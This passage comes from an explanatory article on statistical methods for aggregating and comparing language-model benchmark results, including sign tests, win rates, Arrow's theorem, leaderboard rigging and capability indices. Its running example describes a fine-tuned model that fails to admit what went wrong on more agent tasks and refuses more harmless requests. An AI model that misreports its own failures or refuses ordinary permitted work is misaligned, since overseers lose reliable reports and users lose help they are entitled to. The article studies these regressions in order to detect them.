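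which here is −12.5/12.75, or −0.98. A significant result needs a z below −1.96. Demšar intends this formula for larger numbers of data sets, but exact tables agree, since with twelve benchmarks they require a smaller sum of 13 or less.

The test still leans towards "improved" because the gains have nearly twice the rank sum of the losses, even though the gains total 13 points and the losses total 23. Ranking reduces the weight of large losses, so a ten-point loss has rank 11 while a two-point gain has rank 8.5. As with the median, the honest reporting score could have fallen to zero without changing the result.

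Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, point out that the Wilcoxon test assumes a symmetric distribution of differences. They recommend choosing between it and the sign test according to whether that assumption is reasonable. It is hard to defend here, because the gains cluster at one or two points while the losses run to twelve. The paired t-test, which compares the mean difference with its standard error, does use the full sizes and leans the other way:

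| Test | What it uses | Direction it leans | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Direction only | Improved | 0.146 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Direction and rank of size | Improved | about 0.33 |
| Paired t-test | Differences in points | Worse | about 0.56 |

None of the three is significant.

Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon test for comparing two algorithms. He distrusts the t-test because it requires comparable scales, assumes normally distributed differences when there are few data sets, and is sensitive to outliers. The sign test assumes only that the data sets are independent, but it is much weaker. The Wilcoxon test is a compromise between the two, since it gives larger differences more weight without letting them dominate.

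It works well in his own example, which compares a decision-tree program with and without a tuned setting on 14 data sets. The tuned version won ten, lost two and tied two, and both losses were under one percentage point on his metric. The sign test and the Wilcoxon test both favoured the tuned version. The Wilcoxon rank sums were 93 to 12, but the sign test's two-sided p was 0.057, just over the usual threshold of 0.05.

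His recommendation suits his purpose of finding an algorithm that does well on many kinds of problems. The data sets then stand in for other problems, and an odd result on one of them is mostly a nuisance. But a developer checking an update cares about particular behaviours. A twelve-point fall in honest reporting matters even if every other benchmark shows a small gain, and neither test will flag it.

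### Benchmarks that move together

The sign test treats each benchmark as an independent coin toss. Adding the five jailbreak tests that brought the mean change up to zero would also change the count from nine wins and three losses to fourteen wins and three losses. The two-sided p-value would drop from 0.146 to 0.013, making the result significant, though the developer would have learned almost nothing new about the model.

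Benchmarks can also be related without being near-duplicates. A model that had simply become quicker to refuse would probably improve on jailbreak resistance, toxicity avoidance and privacy together. If the average correlation between winning on one benchmark and winning on another is r, and the change has no overall tendency to help or harm, the standard deviation of the win count is

√(k(1 + (k − 1)r))/2.

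If two models are equally likely to win each of twelve independent benchmarks, the expected number of wins for each model is six, with a standard deviation of 1.73. Nine wins are therefore 1.73 standard deviations above the expected number. If the correlation between the outcomes of any two benchmarks is r = 0.3, the standard deviation is 3.59 and nine wins are only 0.84 standard deviations above. The twelve benchmarks then carry about as much information as 2.8 independent ones, calculated as k/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of benchmarks.

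McKenzie and Brennan deal with this by letting each study contribute only one outcome. In their invented example, 15 trials of midwife-led care report 32 measures of satisfaction, as many as 11 from a single trial, and the reviewers select one per trial using rules they wrote beforehand. An evaluator can similarly give each group of related benchmarks one vote. With the categories used earlier for averaging, the running example has a gain in one category, security and harmful content, and losses in two, honesty and usefulness. Nine wins and three losses therefore become one win and two losses, or two of each if the evaluator splits security from harmful content.

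### Missing benchmarks and intolerable losses

A win count covers only the benchmarks that somebody ran. Without the tests for harmless requests and honest reporting, the fine-tuned model would win nine to one, with a two-sided p of 0.021. The developer could then report a statistically significant improvement, even though leaving out the tests had not changed the model's faults. This can happen without anyone hiding a result, because many developers would not think to test how an agent reports its own failures.

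Even when the suite includes those tests, a model can win more tests than it loses and still lose some of them badly. The fine-tuned model fails to help with 40 more of the 400 harmless requests, and fails to admit what went wrong in 24 more of the 200 agent tasks. A one-point gain in privacy does not make up for that if someone relies on the model's reports to decide which work to check. A user who never gives the model tools may not mind. Whether the losses are tolerable therefore depends on how the model is used, not on how many tests it wins.

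### Three wins and two losses in a published paper

Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, present a safety-training method called ADVSAFE. They fine-tune reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on 1,000 examples of a stronger model explaining why a disguised request is harmful and then declining it. To see whether this damages general ability, they run five benchmarks before and after. For their main model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the results were:

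| Benchmark | Questions | Before | After | Change in points | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 1,319 | 81.96 | 85.44 | +3.48 | +46 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 30 | 53.33 | 56.67 | +3.34 | +1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 53.03 | 53.54 | +0.51 | +1 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge) | 12,032 | 49.12 | 47.82 | −1.30 | about −156 |
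| MATH-500 (advanced maths) | 500 | 86.20 | 82.40 | −3.80 | −19 |

The last column assumes that each set has its standard size, which fits the published percentages. It also assumes one answer per question, since the paper uses greedy decoding, where the model always chooses the most likely next piece of text. Although greedy decoding makes a run easier to repeat, it doesn't make 30 questions more representative of competition mathematics.

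Two of the fine-tuned model's three wins, on AIME and GPQA-Diamond, are by one question each. If it had missed one more question on each benchmark, both would have been ties, and it would have trailed two to one instead of leading three to two. Shen and colleagues describe the AIME result, a gain of one question, as an improvement of 3.34 points, and the MATH-500 result, a loss of 19 questions, as "only a modest 3.80-point drop".

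Five benchmarks are too few for a two-sided sign test to reach significance at the 0.05 level, since even five wins out of five give a p of 0.063. Three wins out of five give a one-sided p of 0.5. The count also ignores the size of each benchmark. *Why vote-counting is bad*, a teaching text, gives an example in which two small studies, totalling 50 people, count for more than one study of 550. Here AIME and GPQA-Diamond, with 228 questions between them, count for more than MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000.

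Shen and colleagues conclude from an average gain of 0.44 points, rather than from the count of wins and losses, that the method has little effect on general ability. The 46 extra correct answers on GSM8K support this conclusion. However, the model answers 127 fewer questions correctly across the five benchmarks combined, a fall of 0.9 percentage points, though this figure mostly reflects MMLU-Pro, which supplies 85 per cent of the questions. The MATH-500 loss is about 1.65 standard errors if we treat the runs as separate samples, which is not conclusive on its own. But MATH-500 scores also fell in five of the seven other models that Shen and colleagues trained, by as much as 8.8 points in one.

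The results for all eight models also show how closely benchmarks can move together. Three of the five are mathematics tests, and in three of the models every benchmark that changed moved in the same direction. Over all 40 comparisons there are 20 wins, 18 losses and two ties, which looks like no effect at all. The split by model family is very different:

| Models | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
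| Four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Four Qwen3 models | 5 | 14 | 1 |

Shen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a DeepSeek model wrote the training examples, and its style of reasoning was probably more familiar to the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models than to the Qwen3 models. They also note that the damage was worst in the two smallest Qwen3 models, which together had no wins, nine losses and one tie.

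## Ranking many models by wins, ranks and votes

A win count compares two models, but a leaderboard may have dozens. An evaluator can extend the count by setting every model against every other model on every benchmark. A model's mean win rate is the share of these contests that it wins. For k benchmarks and M models,

mean win rate = (wins + ½ × ties)/(k(M − 1)),

because each model meets M − 1 opponents on each of the k benchmarks. HELM introduced this measure to many readers in 2022. As Liang and colleagues explain, a model that came top on every benchmark would score 1, and for a model on 0.5 a randomly chosen contest is a coin flip. With only two models, the mean win rate is the win count in another form. The fine-tuned model in the running example has 0.75 and its predecessor 0.25.

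### Average ranks, Borda points and Elo ratings

An evaluator could instead average each model's rank over the benchmarks. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a suite of forecasting tasks, prove that this always gives the same order. A model in place r on a benchmark has r − 1 models above it, so it beats M − r of its M − 1 opponents. Its win rate on that benchmark is

(M − r)/(M − 1) = 1 − (r − 1)/(M − 1).

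Averaging both sides over the benchmarks gives

mean win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1)/(M − 1).

The model with the lowest average rank therefore has the highest mean win rate. This holds with ties if tied models share the average of their places, which is equivalent to counting each tie as half a win for both models.

The Borda count, a voting rule from eighteenth-century France, gives M − 1 points for first place, M − 2 for second and so on down to zero for last. A model therefore earns one point for each model it beats on a benchmark, and its total across the k benchmarks is its mean win rate multiplied by k(M − 1). *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes HELM's rule as a Borda count.

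The Bradley-Terry model estimates a strength θ for each model from its wins and losses. It assumes that model j beats model m with probability

P(j beats m) = 1/(1 + e^−(θⱼ − θₘ)).

Elo ratings put these strengths on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Shchur and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry strengths rank models in the same order as their mean win rates if all models ran the same benchmarks. The best-fitting strengths make each model's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. A stronger model has a better chance than a weaker one against any third opponent, and a better than even chance when the two meet, so its expected and actual wins must both be higher. If models have faced different opponents, the two orders can differ, because wins against strong opponents count for more in Bradley-Terry.

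### How the weakest model can change the winner

Suppose three models run five benchmarks, with these results:

| Benchmarks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 and 5 | B | C | A |

A beats B by three benchmarks to two. With only those two models on the leaderboard, A leads. Adding C puts B ahead:

| Model | Mean win rate without C | Mean win rate with C | Average rank with C | Borda points with C |
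|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 7 |
| C | | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2 |

Although neither A nor B has changed, adding C changed the winner because B beat C on all five benchmarks and A beat it on only three. Elo ratings have the same problem. A is about 70 points ahead when the ratings are fitted to A and B alone, but B is about 53 points ahead when C is included. The fitted model then gives B a 58 per cent chance of beating A, although B won only 40 per cent of their contests.

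Counting C has some merit because it gives a rough idea of how large the gaps between A and B are. On benchmarks 4 and 5, A fell far enough behind B for C to fit between them, while B never fell that far behind A on the benchmarks that A won. But this measure of the gaps depends on which models other developers happen to have released. If C's developer added two near-copies that always finished next to C, A would stay at 0.6 and B would rise to 0.85.

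The same effect can expose a large regression. Suppose the running example's two models join a crowded leaderboard with one rival in each one-point step on every benchmark. The fine-tuned model overtakes 13 rivals through its gains and falls behind 23 through its losses. It still beats its predecessor nine to three, but that lead of six is smaller than its net loss of ten against the rivals, so the older version ranks higher. On a sparse leaderboard, the regression could have little effect on the ranking. If no rival scored between 58 and 70 on honest reporting, the twelve-point fall would make the model lose only one contest, the one against its predecessor.

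Mean win rate is also a poor way to track one model over time. B's rate rose from 0.4 to 0.7 although B did not improve, and a model's rate can fall simply because better models are added to the comparison.

### Similar win rates, very different errors

*InstructEval* (2023), a study of how to choose instructions for language models, criticises HELM's win rates for hiding the size of the differences between models. Results from Shchur and colleagues, who ran 21 forecasting methods on 100 tasks, show how much win rates can hide. Alongside the mean win rate, they reported a skill score, the typical percentage by which a method reduces error relative to a simple baseline, calculated from a geometric mean of error ratios.

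CatBoost, a machine-learning method, and AutoETS, a statistical one, had similar mean win rates of 34.4 and 33.0 per cent. Their skill scores were +23.0 and −26.8 per cent, meaning that CatBoost's error was nearly a quarter lower than the baseline's and AutoETS's was more than a quarter higher. Yet the baseline had a mean win rate of only 19.6 per cent. AutoETS presumably did reasonably well on many tasks and very badly on a few, and the size of those failures hardly affected its win rate.

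The skill score always compares a method with the same baseline, so adding a new method cannot reverse the order of two existing ones, as it can with the win rate. However, the skill score is a geometric mean, so large gains can offset losses.

### Why HELM went back to the mean

In 2022 Liang and colleagues published a separate win rate for each metric and left the question of a single overall number for later work. They did not believe that any one way of combining metrics could reflect all values and circumstances, though they thought single numbers were useful, as GDP and calorie counts are. Their separate rankings showed differences that one number would have hidden. The model T0++ was the most toxic in head-to-head comparisons but one of the three least gender-biased. OpenAI's davinci was one of the less toxic models but one of the four most biased.

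HELM's general-purpose leaderboards before 2025, HELM Classic and HELM Lite, used the mean win rate as their headline score. Win rates suited HELM because its tests used metrics with different scales, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026).

In March 2025, Xu, Mai and Liang introduced a leaderboard of 22 models on five benchmarks in *HELM Capabilities*. They ranked the models by mean score instead of mean win rate because the win rate depends on which models are compared, and because small variations in scores can reverse ranks.

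The second problem is worst when models are close together. Suppose ten of the 22 models lie within one point of each other on a benchmark. A model that slips from the top of this group to the bottom loses nine more of its 21 comparisons there. The slip lowers its mean win rate over five benchmarks by 0.086, but its mean score by at most 0.002.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean score of 0.679, although other models were best on four of the five benchmarks:

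| Benchmark | What it tests | Best model | That model's overall place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2nd |
| GPQA | Graduate-level reasoning | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2nd |
| IFEval | Instruction following | Palmyra-X-004 | Joint 9th |
| WildBench | Dialogue | DeepSeek v3 | 3rd |

Xu and colleagues attribute Gemini's lead mainly to its high score on the fifth benchmark, Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. For a reader choosing a model for anything else, the separate benchmark scores would have been a better guide.

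The lead was also only 0.005, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet second at 0.674. GPQA has 448 questions, so a model that answered 60 per cent of them correctly would have a standard error of 2.3 points. A shift of that size on GPQA would move the mean of the five benchmarks by almost the whole lead. Going back to the mean made the ranking less sensitive to small variations, but the top two models could still easily have swapped places.

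To put all five scores on the same scale, Xu and colleagues converted WildBench's 1-to-10 ratings to a range from 0 to 1. The other four scores were already accuracies, so this conversion was much easier to defend than one involving bits per byte.

### Benchmarks as voters

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats benchmarks as voters and models as candidates. Each benchmark ranks the models, and the aggregation rule works like an election. This makes it possible to apply social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Rofin and colleagues had already applied it in Vote'n'Rank, a framework first proposed in 2022 with eight voting procedures for ranking models. But evaluators still have to choose among such procedures, which can produce different winners. In the five-benchmark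 example, A leads on first places, but B leads on the Borda count.

Social choice theory also limits what any procedure of this kind can achieve. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of benchmark rankings.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, so that if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
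- If every benchmark puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- No single benchmark settles every comparison regardless of the others.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each benchmark orders A and B.

Arrow called the last condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Mean win rate violates it, as the arrival of C showed.

An evaluator can satisfy this condition by holding a separate majority vote on each pair of models. In the same example, A beats each of B and C by three benchmarks to two, so it comes first whether or not C is included. But majority votes can form a cycle. Suppose one benchmark ranks the models A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, and no model comes first. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

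The majority winner may also be a risky choice. A beat B on three of the five benchmarks but came last on the other two, while B never came lower than second. Someone who wants to avoid serious weaknesses may reasonably prefer B.

Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to the mean score, because the mean uses more information than the rankings. Adding model C cannot change the order of A's and B's means. But a mean requires points on different benchmarks to be comparable, and Zhang and Hardt warn that a benchmark with an unusually wide spread of scores can dominate the result. An evaluator therefore has to rely on a common scale, let new models affect the order of existing ones, or accept that there may be no consistent order.

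### Diversity against stability

Arrow's theorem shows that problems are possible, but not how often or how badly they affect real leaderboards, so Zhang and Hardt measured two properties of existing suites. Diversity is how much the benchmarks' rankings disagree. It is 0 if all the benchmarks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings look random. Sensitivity is how much the overall ranking can shift after a change that should not affect it.

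For leaderboards based on win rates, researchers ranked the top fifth of the models against one another, then searched the remaining four fifths for the group whose addition would most disturb that order. On more than half of the eleven leaderboards they tested, at least one model moved half the maximum possible distance or more.

The worst cases are less dramatic than they sound, because some of these top groups were small. On one leaderboard of 26 image generators, adding weaker models reversed 40 per cent of the pairs in the top fifth, but that group had only about five models, so this means four of ten pairs. The search also looked for the most disruptive additions, and an ordinary new model would usually change the order much less. The reversals still matter because readers of a leaderboard care most about the order of the leading models.

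For leaderboards based on mean scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the correct answers in each benchmark with random ones. This should not change which of two models does better on a benchmark, but it narrows the gap between them. If half the answers remain intact, a ten-point gap becomes about five points. The test therefore has the same effect as changing the benchmarks' weights in the average, and results from two suites show how much the weights can matter:

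| Suite | Diversity | Pairs reversed | Largest move, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard (6 tasks) | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE (8 tasks) | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

These are again the largest changes the search found, and some of them come from reducing a task's weight to almost zero. When Zhang and Hardt required at least half of each task's answers to remain intact, no task could have more than twice the weight of another. Under that restriction, 13 per cent of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still reverse, and one of its 100 models could move about 45 places.

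More diverse suites were generally less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96 for suites based on mean scores and 0.61 for those based on win rates. Zhang and Hardt suggest that the win-rate correlation is lower partly because they had to estimate missing scores.

Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. A suite of 100 copies of one benchmark would produce a perfectly stable ranking, because every copy would agree, but it would be no more informative than a single copy. A diverse suite is more likely to include a benchmark on which a model has become worse. Evaluators who want to find regressions should therefore be wary of dropping benchmarks just because they disagree with the rest, even if dropping them would make the overall ranking more stable.

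### When majority votes give a consistent ranking

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, including ones that may never occur in practice. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether real results are more orderly. In its main test, the voters are different metrics on the same subject of the MMLU knowledge test, rather than different benchmarks. The metrics are four versions of accuracy, plus running time and output length, both of which are better when lower.

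Gordienko and colleagues searched different combinations of models and metrics and found circles in real results for 51 of the 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. The researchers also found cases where adding a model changed the order of the others. In world history, adding Llama-2, the least accurate model, to 15 others dropped Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth by average rank, behind two models it had led.

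Gordienko and colleagues tested for three patterns, each of which guarantees a consistent majority ranking that also meets Arrow's other conditions. (The first two require an odd number of metrics.)

- Single-peaked rankings: the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric has a favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. If the line runs from small to large models, for example, speed may favour one end and accuracy a point near the other.
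- Group-separable rankings: in any selection of models, there is a group that every metric places entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- Near-agreement: any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

They tried 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. The table gives the share of combinations in which each pattern held on all 57 subjects:

| Pattern | All combinations | Accuracy metrics only | With time or length |
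|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 40.9% | 99.0% | 33.1% |
| Group-separable | 34.7% | 88.0% | 27.5% |
| Near-agreement | 13.2% | 79.3% | 4.3% |

The high figures in the middle column are unsurprising, because the four accuracy metrics differ mainly in how much extra text or variation in formatting they accept. Arrow's conflict is easiest to avoid when the voters measure nearly the same thing, and then there is less need for a vote. The last column is more relevant to a suite that covers, say, both jailbreak resistance and helpfulness, but it does not show how often such a suite would fit the patterns, because time and length are not benchmarks of behaviour. Many of the comparisons involved only three to five models, and the patterns became rarer as the number of models grew.

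A majority vote can give a consistent ranking even if none of the patterns holds. In a separate test on 80 data sets from OpenML, a public collection, only four fitted a pattern, but 40 had consistent rankings. On another 21, one model beat every other model despite a circle among the models below it. Gordienko and colleagues therefore recommend checking the majority votes directly. If they give no consistent ranking, the evaluator should look for a model that beats all the others. If there isn't one, they suggest publishing a shortlist, which is the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it.

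### How many tests a developer would have to cheat on

Developers can also raise a model's rank by training it on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many tasks a developer would have to include in training for a given model to reach first place. The calculation assumes that the model then gets a perfect score on those tasks, that its other scores stay the same, and that no other developer reacts. The table gives the median over all models in each suite:

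| Aggregation rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |
| Mean score | 13 | 16 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |

Mean win rate is the hardest to manipulate because a model cannot do better than first place on any task. Suppose the leader on a 24-task suite has a mean win rate of 0.95 and a typical model has 0.5. If the typical model's developer trains it on a task, its win rate there rises to 1, which is only 0.05 above the leader's average, while it stays 0.45 behind on every other task. The developer would need to train on 22 of the 24 tasks to catch up.

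Now suppose the leader's mean score is 0.75 and the typical model's is again 0.5. Each perfect score puts the typical model 0.25 ahead of the leader's average, which offsets one task on which it is 0.25 behind. Training on twelve tasks would be enough for a tie. These round numbers are invented, but they are close to the published medians for BIG-Bench Hard.

The medians describe models in the middle of the field, whose developers have little prospect of reaching first place. The more serious risk comes from models already near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98 per cent of the models (about 44) could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer under the mean, compared with 0.49 per cent (about 22) under mean win rate and 0.33 per cent (about 15) under pairwise majority. Mean win rate therefore still has an advantage over the mean, but pairwise majority does better. On MMLU, the shares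 are 14 per cent (three models) under the mean and 5 per cent (one model) under each of the other two rules. That one model must be the existing leader, which needs no training. The MMLU figures come from only 22 models, so they are very uncertain.

Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. This offers little protection against cheating in practice, because ordinary optimisation software found the smallest set for every model in both suites. Their assumptions probably make cheating look easier than it is, since training on leaked questions may raise a score only partly and may harm performance on other tasks. But the same assumptions apply to every rule, so the comparison between rules is more reliable than the exact numbers.

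Gordienko and colleagues' results do not overturn HELM's reasons for abandoning mean win rate. They concern training on test questions, which changes a model's own scores, whereas HELM's first objection was that a model's position can depend on which other models are present. Developers can exploit that too. The 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard came from only 718 accounts, and many were close variants of one another. A developer could add variants that rank just below its main model but above a rival on the rival's weak benchmarks, as the copies of C did for B. A developer that had tested many variants privately could choose which to submit. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on other models as a drawback of the rule, but their calculation keeps the list of models fixed and so does not measure it.

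The mean was a reasonable choice for HELM Capabilities, which had 22 models and five benchmarks with scores already on similar scales. Mean win rate is easier to justify for a large suite with public questions and metrics that have no common scale. An evaluator who uses it could compare every model with a fixed panel of opponents. New models could then no longer reverse the order of existing ones, although the choice of panel would still affect the result.

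## Scores built on one underlying ability, and what safety benchmarks add

Means and win rates are easiest to interpret when every model has run every benchmark, which is rare. A latent ability score can be estimated without a full table. It is the single number per model that best explains the model's scores on the benchmarks it has run, and it is inferred because ability can't be observed directly. The method resembles the Bradley-Terry model, which infers strengths from wins and losses, except that it matches each AI model against benchmarks instead of other AI models.

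### From ability to score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, borrow the idea from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. They assume that

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. As ability rises, the score follows an S-shaped logistic curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent, and the slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. According to the online essay *A benchmark is a sensor*, a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive, but only to a narrow range of abilities. A wider spread of questions covers more models less precisely.

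The table uses some of Ho and colleagues' ability estimates. On their scale, WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The harder benchmark is invented, with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4. The scores are the formula's predictions, not test results.

| Model | Estimated ability | WinoGrande | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 80 | 1 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83 | 3 |
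| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85 | 5 |
| o3-high | 2.51 | 92 | 51 |
| GPT-5-high | 2.65 | 93 | 65 |

The 0.14-unit gap in ability between o3-high and GPT-5-high corresponds to one point on WinoGrande and 14 points on the harder benchmark. The gap in ability between Claude 2.0 and GPT-4 is larger, but their scores on the harder benchmark barely differ because both fail nearly every item.

### How overlapping results join separate suites

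Ho and colleagues had 1,324 results for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about 19 per cent of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared error between predicted and actual scores. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's values in advance.

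This lets us compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model A scored 73 per cent on benchmark X, model B scored 50 on benchmark Y, and model L scored 50 on X and 27 on Y. If both slopes are 1, a score of 50 means that a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73 means that it is one unit above, and 27 means that it is one unit below. L's ability therefore equals the difficulty of X and is one unit below that of Y, so Y is one unit harder than X. A is one unit above X and B is level with Y, so A and B have the same ability. Averaging the available scores would have put A 23 points ahead because X is the easier benchmark.

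The result depends heavily on L. If L were unusually weak at what Y measures, Y would look harder than it is and B would be rated too highly. More shared models reduce this risk. Ho and colleagues include only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, the research organisation where Ho and Denain work, uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum.

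A score of 150 means nothing by itself, but differences between models can be informative. When the index was new, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the index to check how outdated the models in academic studies were. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

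Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the index should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ and objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of these steps. A check by Ho and colleagues gives the objection some support, because a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fitted their data about as well as the S-shaped curve. The scores alone therefore do not determine how far apart two models should be.

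Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the index fits all the data jointly, so new results can also shift the value of a model that nobody has retested. Suppose a fourth model in the example scores 50 on X and 38 on Y, a gap of only half a unit. The fit would now put Y between half a unit and one unit above X, and B would drop below A.

New benchmarks are especially likely to cause revisions. Few models do well on them at first, and Ho and colleagues think this makes the fit overestimate the benchmarks' difficulty. The method has also changed, from least squares in the 2025 paper to a Bayesian version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, that builds uncertainty into its results. An ECI value should therefore be reported with a date, just as an Artificial Analysis score should be reported with a version number.

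Near-duplicate benchmarks are as much of a problem for these scores as for a plain mean. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit.

### Why an isolated regression looks like misfit

The fit gives each model the single ability value whose predicted scores are closest overall to the model's actual scores. The residual on each benchmark is the difference between the actual score and the predicted one.

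To apply this to the running example, suppose that the untuned model has an ability of 0, every slope is 1, and the difficulties reproduce its twelve scores exactly. The ability that best fits the fine-tuned model's scores is then −0.023. Three of the benchmarks show what happens to the regressions:

| Benchmark | Actual change | Change predicted from the new ability | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
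| Jailbreak resistance | +2 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| Answering harmless requests that sound dangerous | −10 | −0.2 | −9.8 |
| Honest reporting of its own failures | −12 | −0.5 | −11.5 |

The ability score shows a very slight general decline. Nearly all of the two large losses is counted as error in the fit, as is the gain in jailbreak resistance.

This is reasonable for an index of long-run progress, which is what Ho and colleagues wanted. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, their predictions explained 71 per cent of the variation in scores on average. They also found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. An evaluator could look for regressions in the same way, but would need the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted scores) as well as the index.

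Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* is a partial remedy. It keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates ability from the scores in one domain. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as we would expect from a model that scores 160 overall. But a domain needs only two benchmarks, and a gain on one can still offset a loss on the other. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent rebuild, uses several abilities instead of one. It should therefore fit the scores better, though a loss confined to a single benchmark is unlikely to get its own axis.

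A more basic limit is that none of the 38 benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' paper tests refusals, privacy or sycophancy, so a model could get worse at all three without its ability score changing.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Safety benchmarks would fill that gap only if they measured something that the capability benchmarks did not. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most from model to model. This sum, which they called the capabilities score, accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the scores.

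They compared the capabilities score with each safety benchmark by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. A selection of the results shows how much safety benchmarks differ:

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model judges everyday moral questions correctly | +0.82 |
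| TruthfulQA | It avoids common falsehoods | +0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike when making decisions | +0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with capability at least as strongly as a typical capability benchmark did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with general capability. They call it "safetywashing" to present a gain in capability as progress on safety, and they recommend that every new safety benchmark be published with its correlation to capability.

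For calibration, the correlation with accuracy depended on the metric. The Brier score, a common metric that also rewards accuracy, had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy across chat models. A metric that isolates calibration error had a correlation of 0.20.

A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be relevant to safety. Truthfulness, for example, is worth having even if it comes with greater capability. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve as models become more capable, but they object to treating that improvement as evidence of separate safety work. They also caution that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

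Correlations across models don't show why one model's score changed, either. For example, a general rise in capability is unlikely to explain the TruthfulQA gains in Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's experiment, because most of the models' other scores fell. The models in *Safetywashing* are also long out of date, and Ren and colleagues advise repeating the check as training methods change.

### Can one agent-safety score replace another?

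Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could rely on a single safety benchmark. They ran up to 22 models on four benchmarks, using the official code and scoring for each:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Models with usable results |
|---|---|---|
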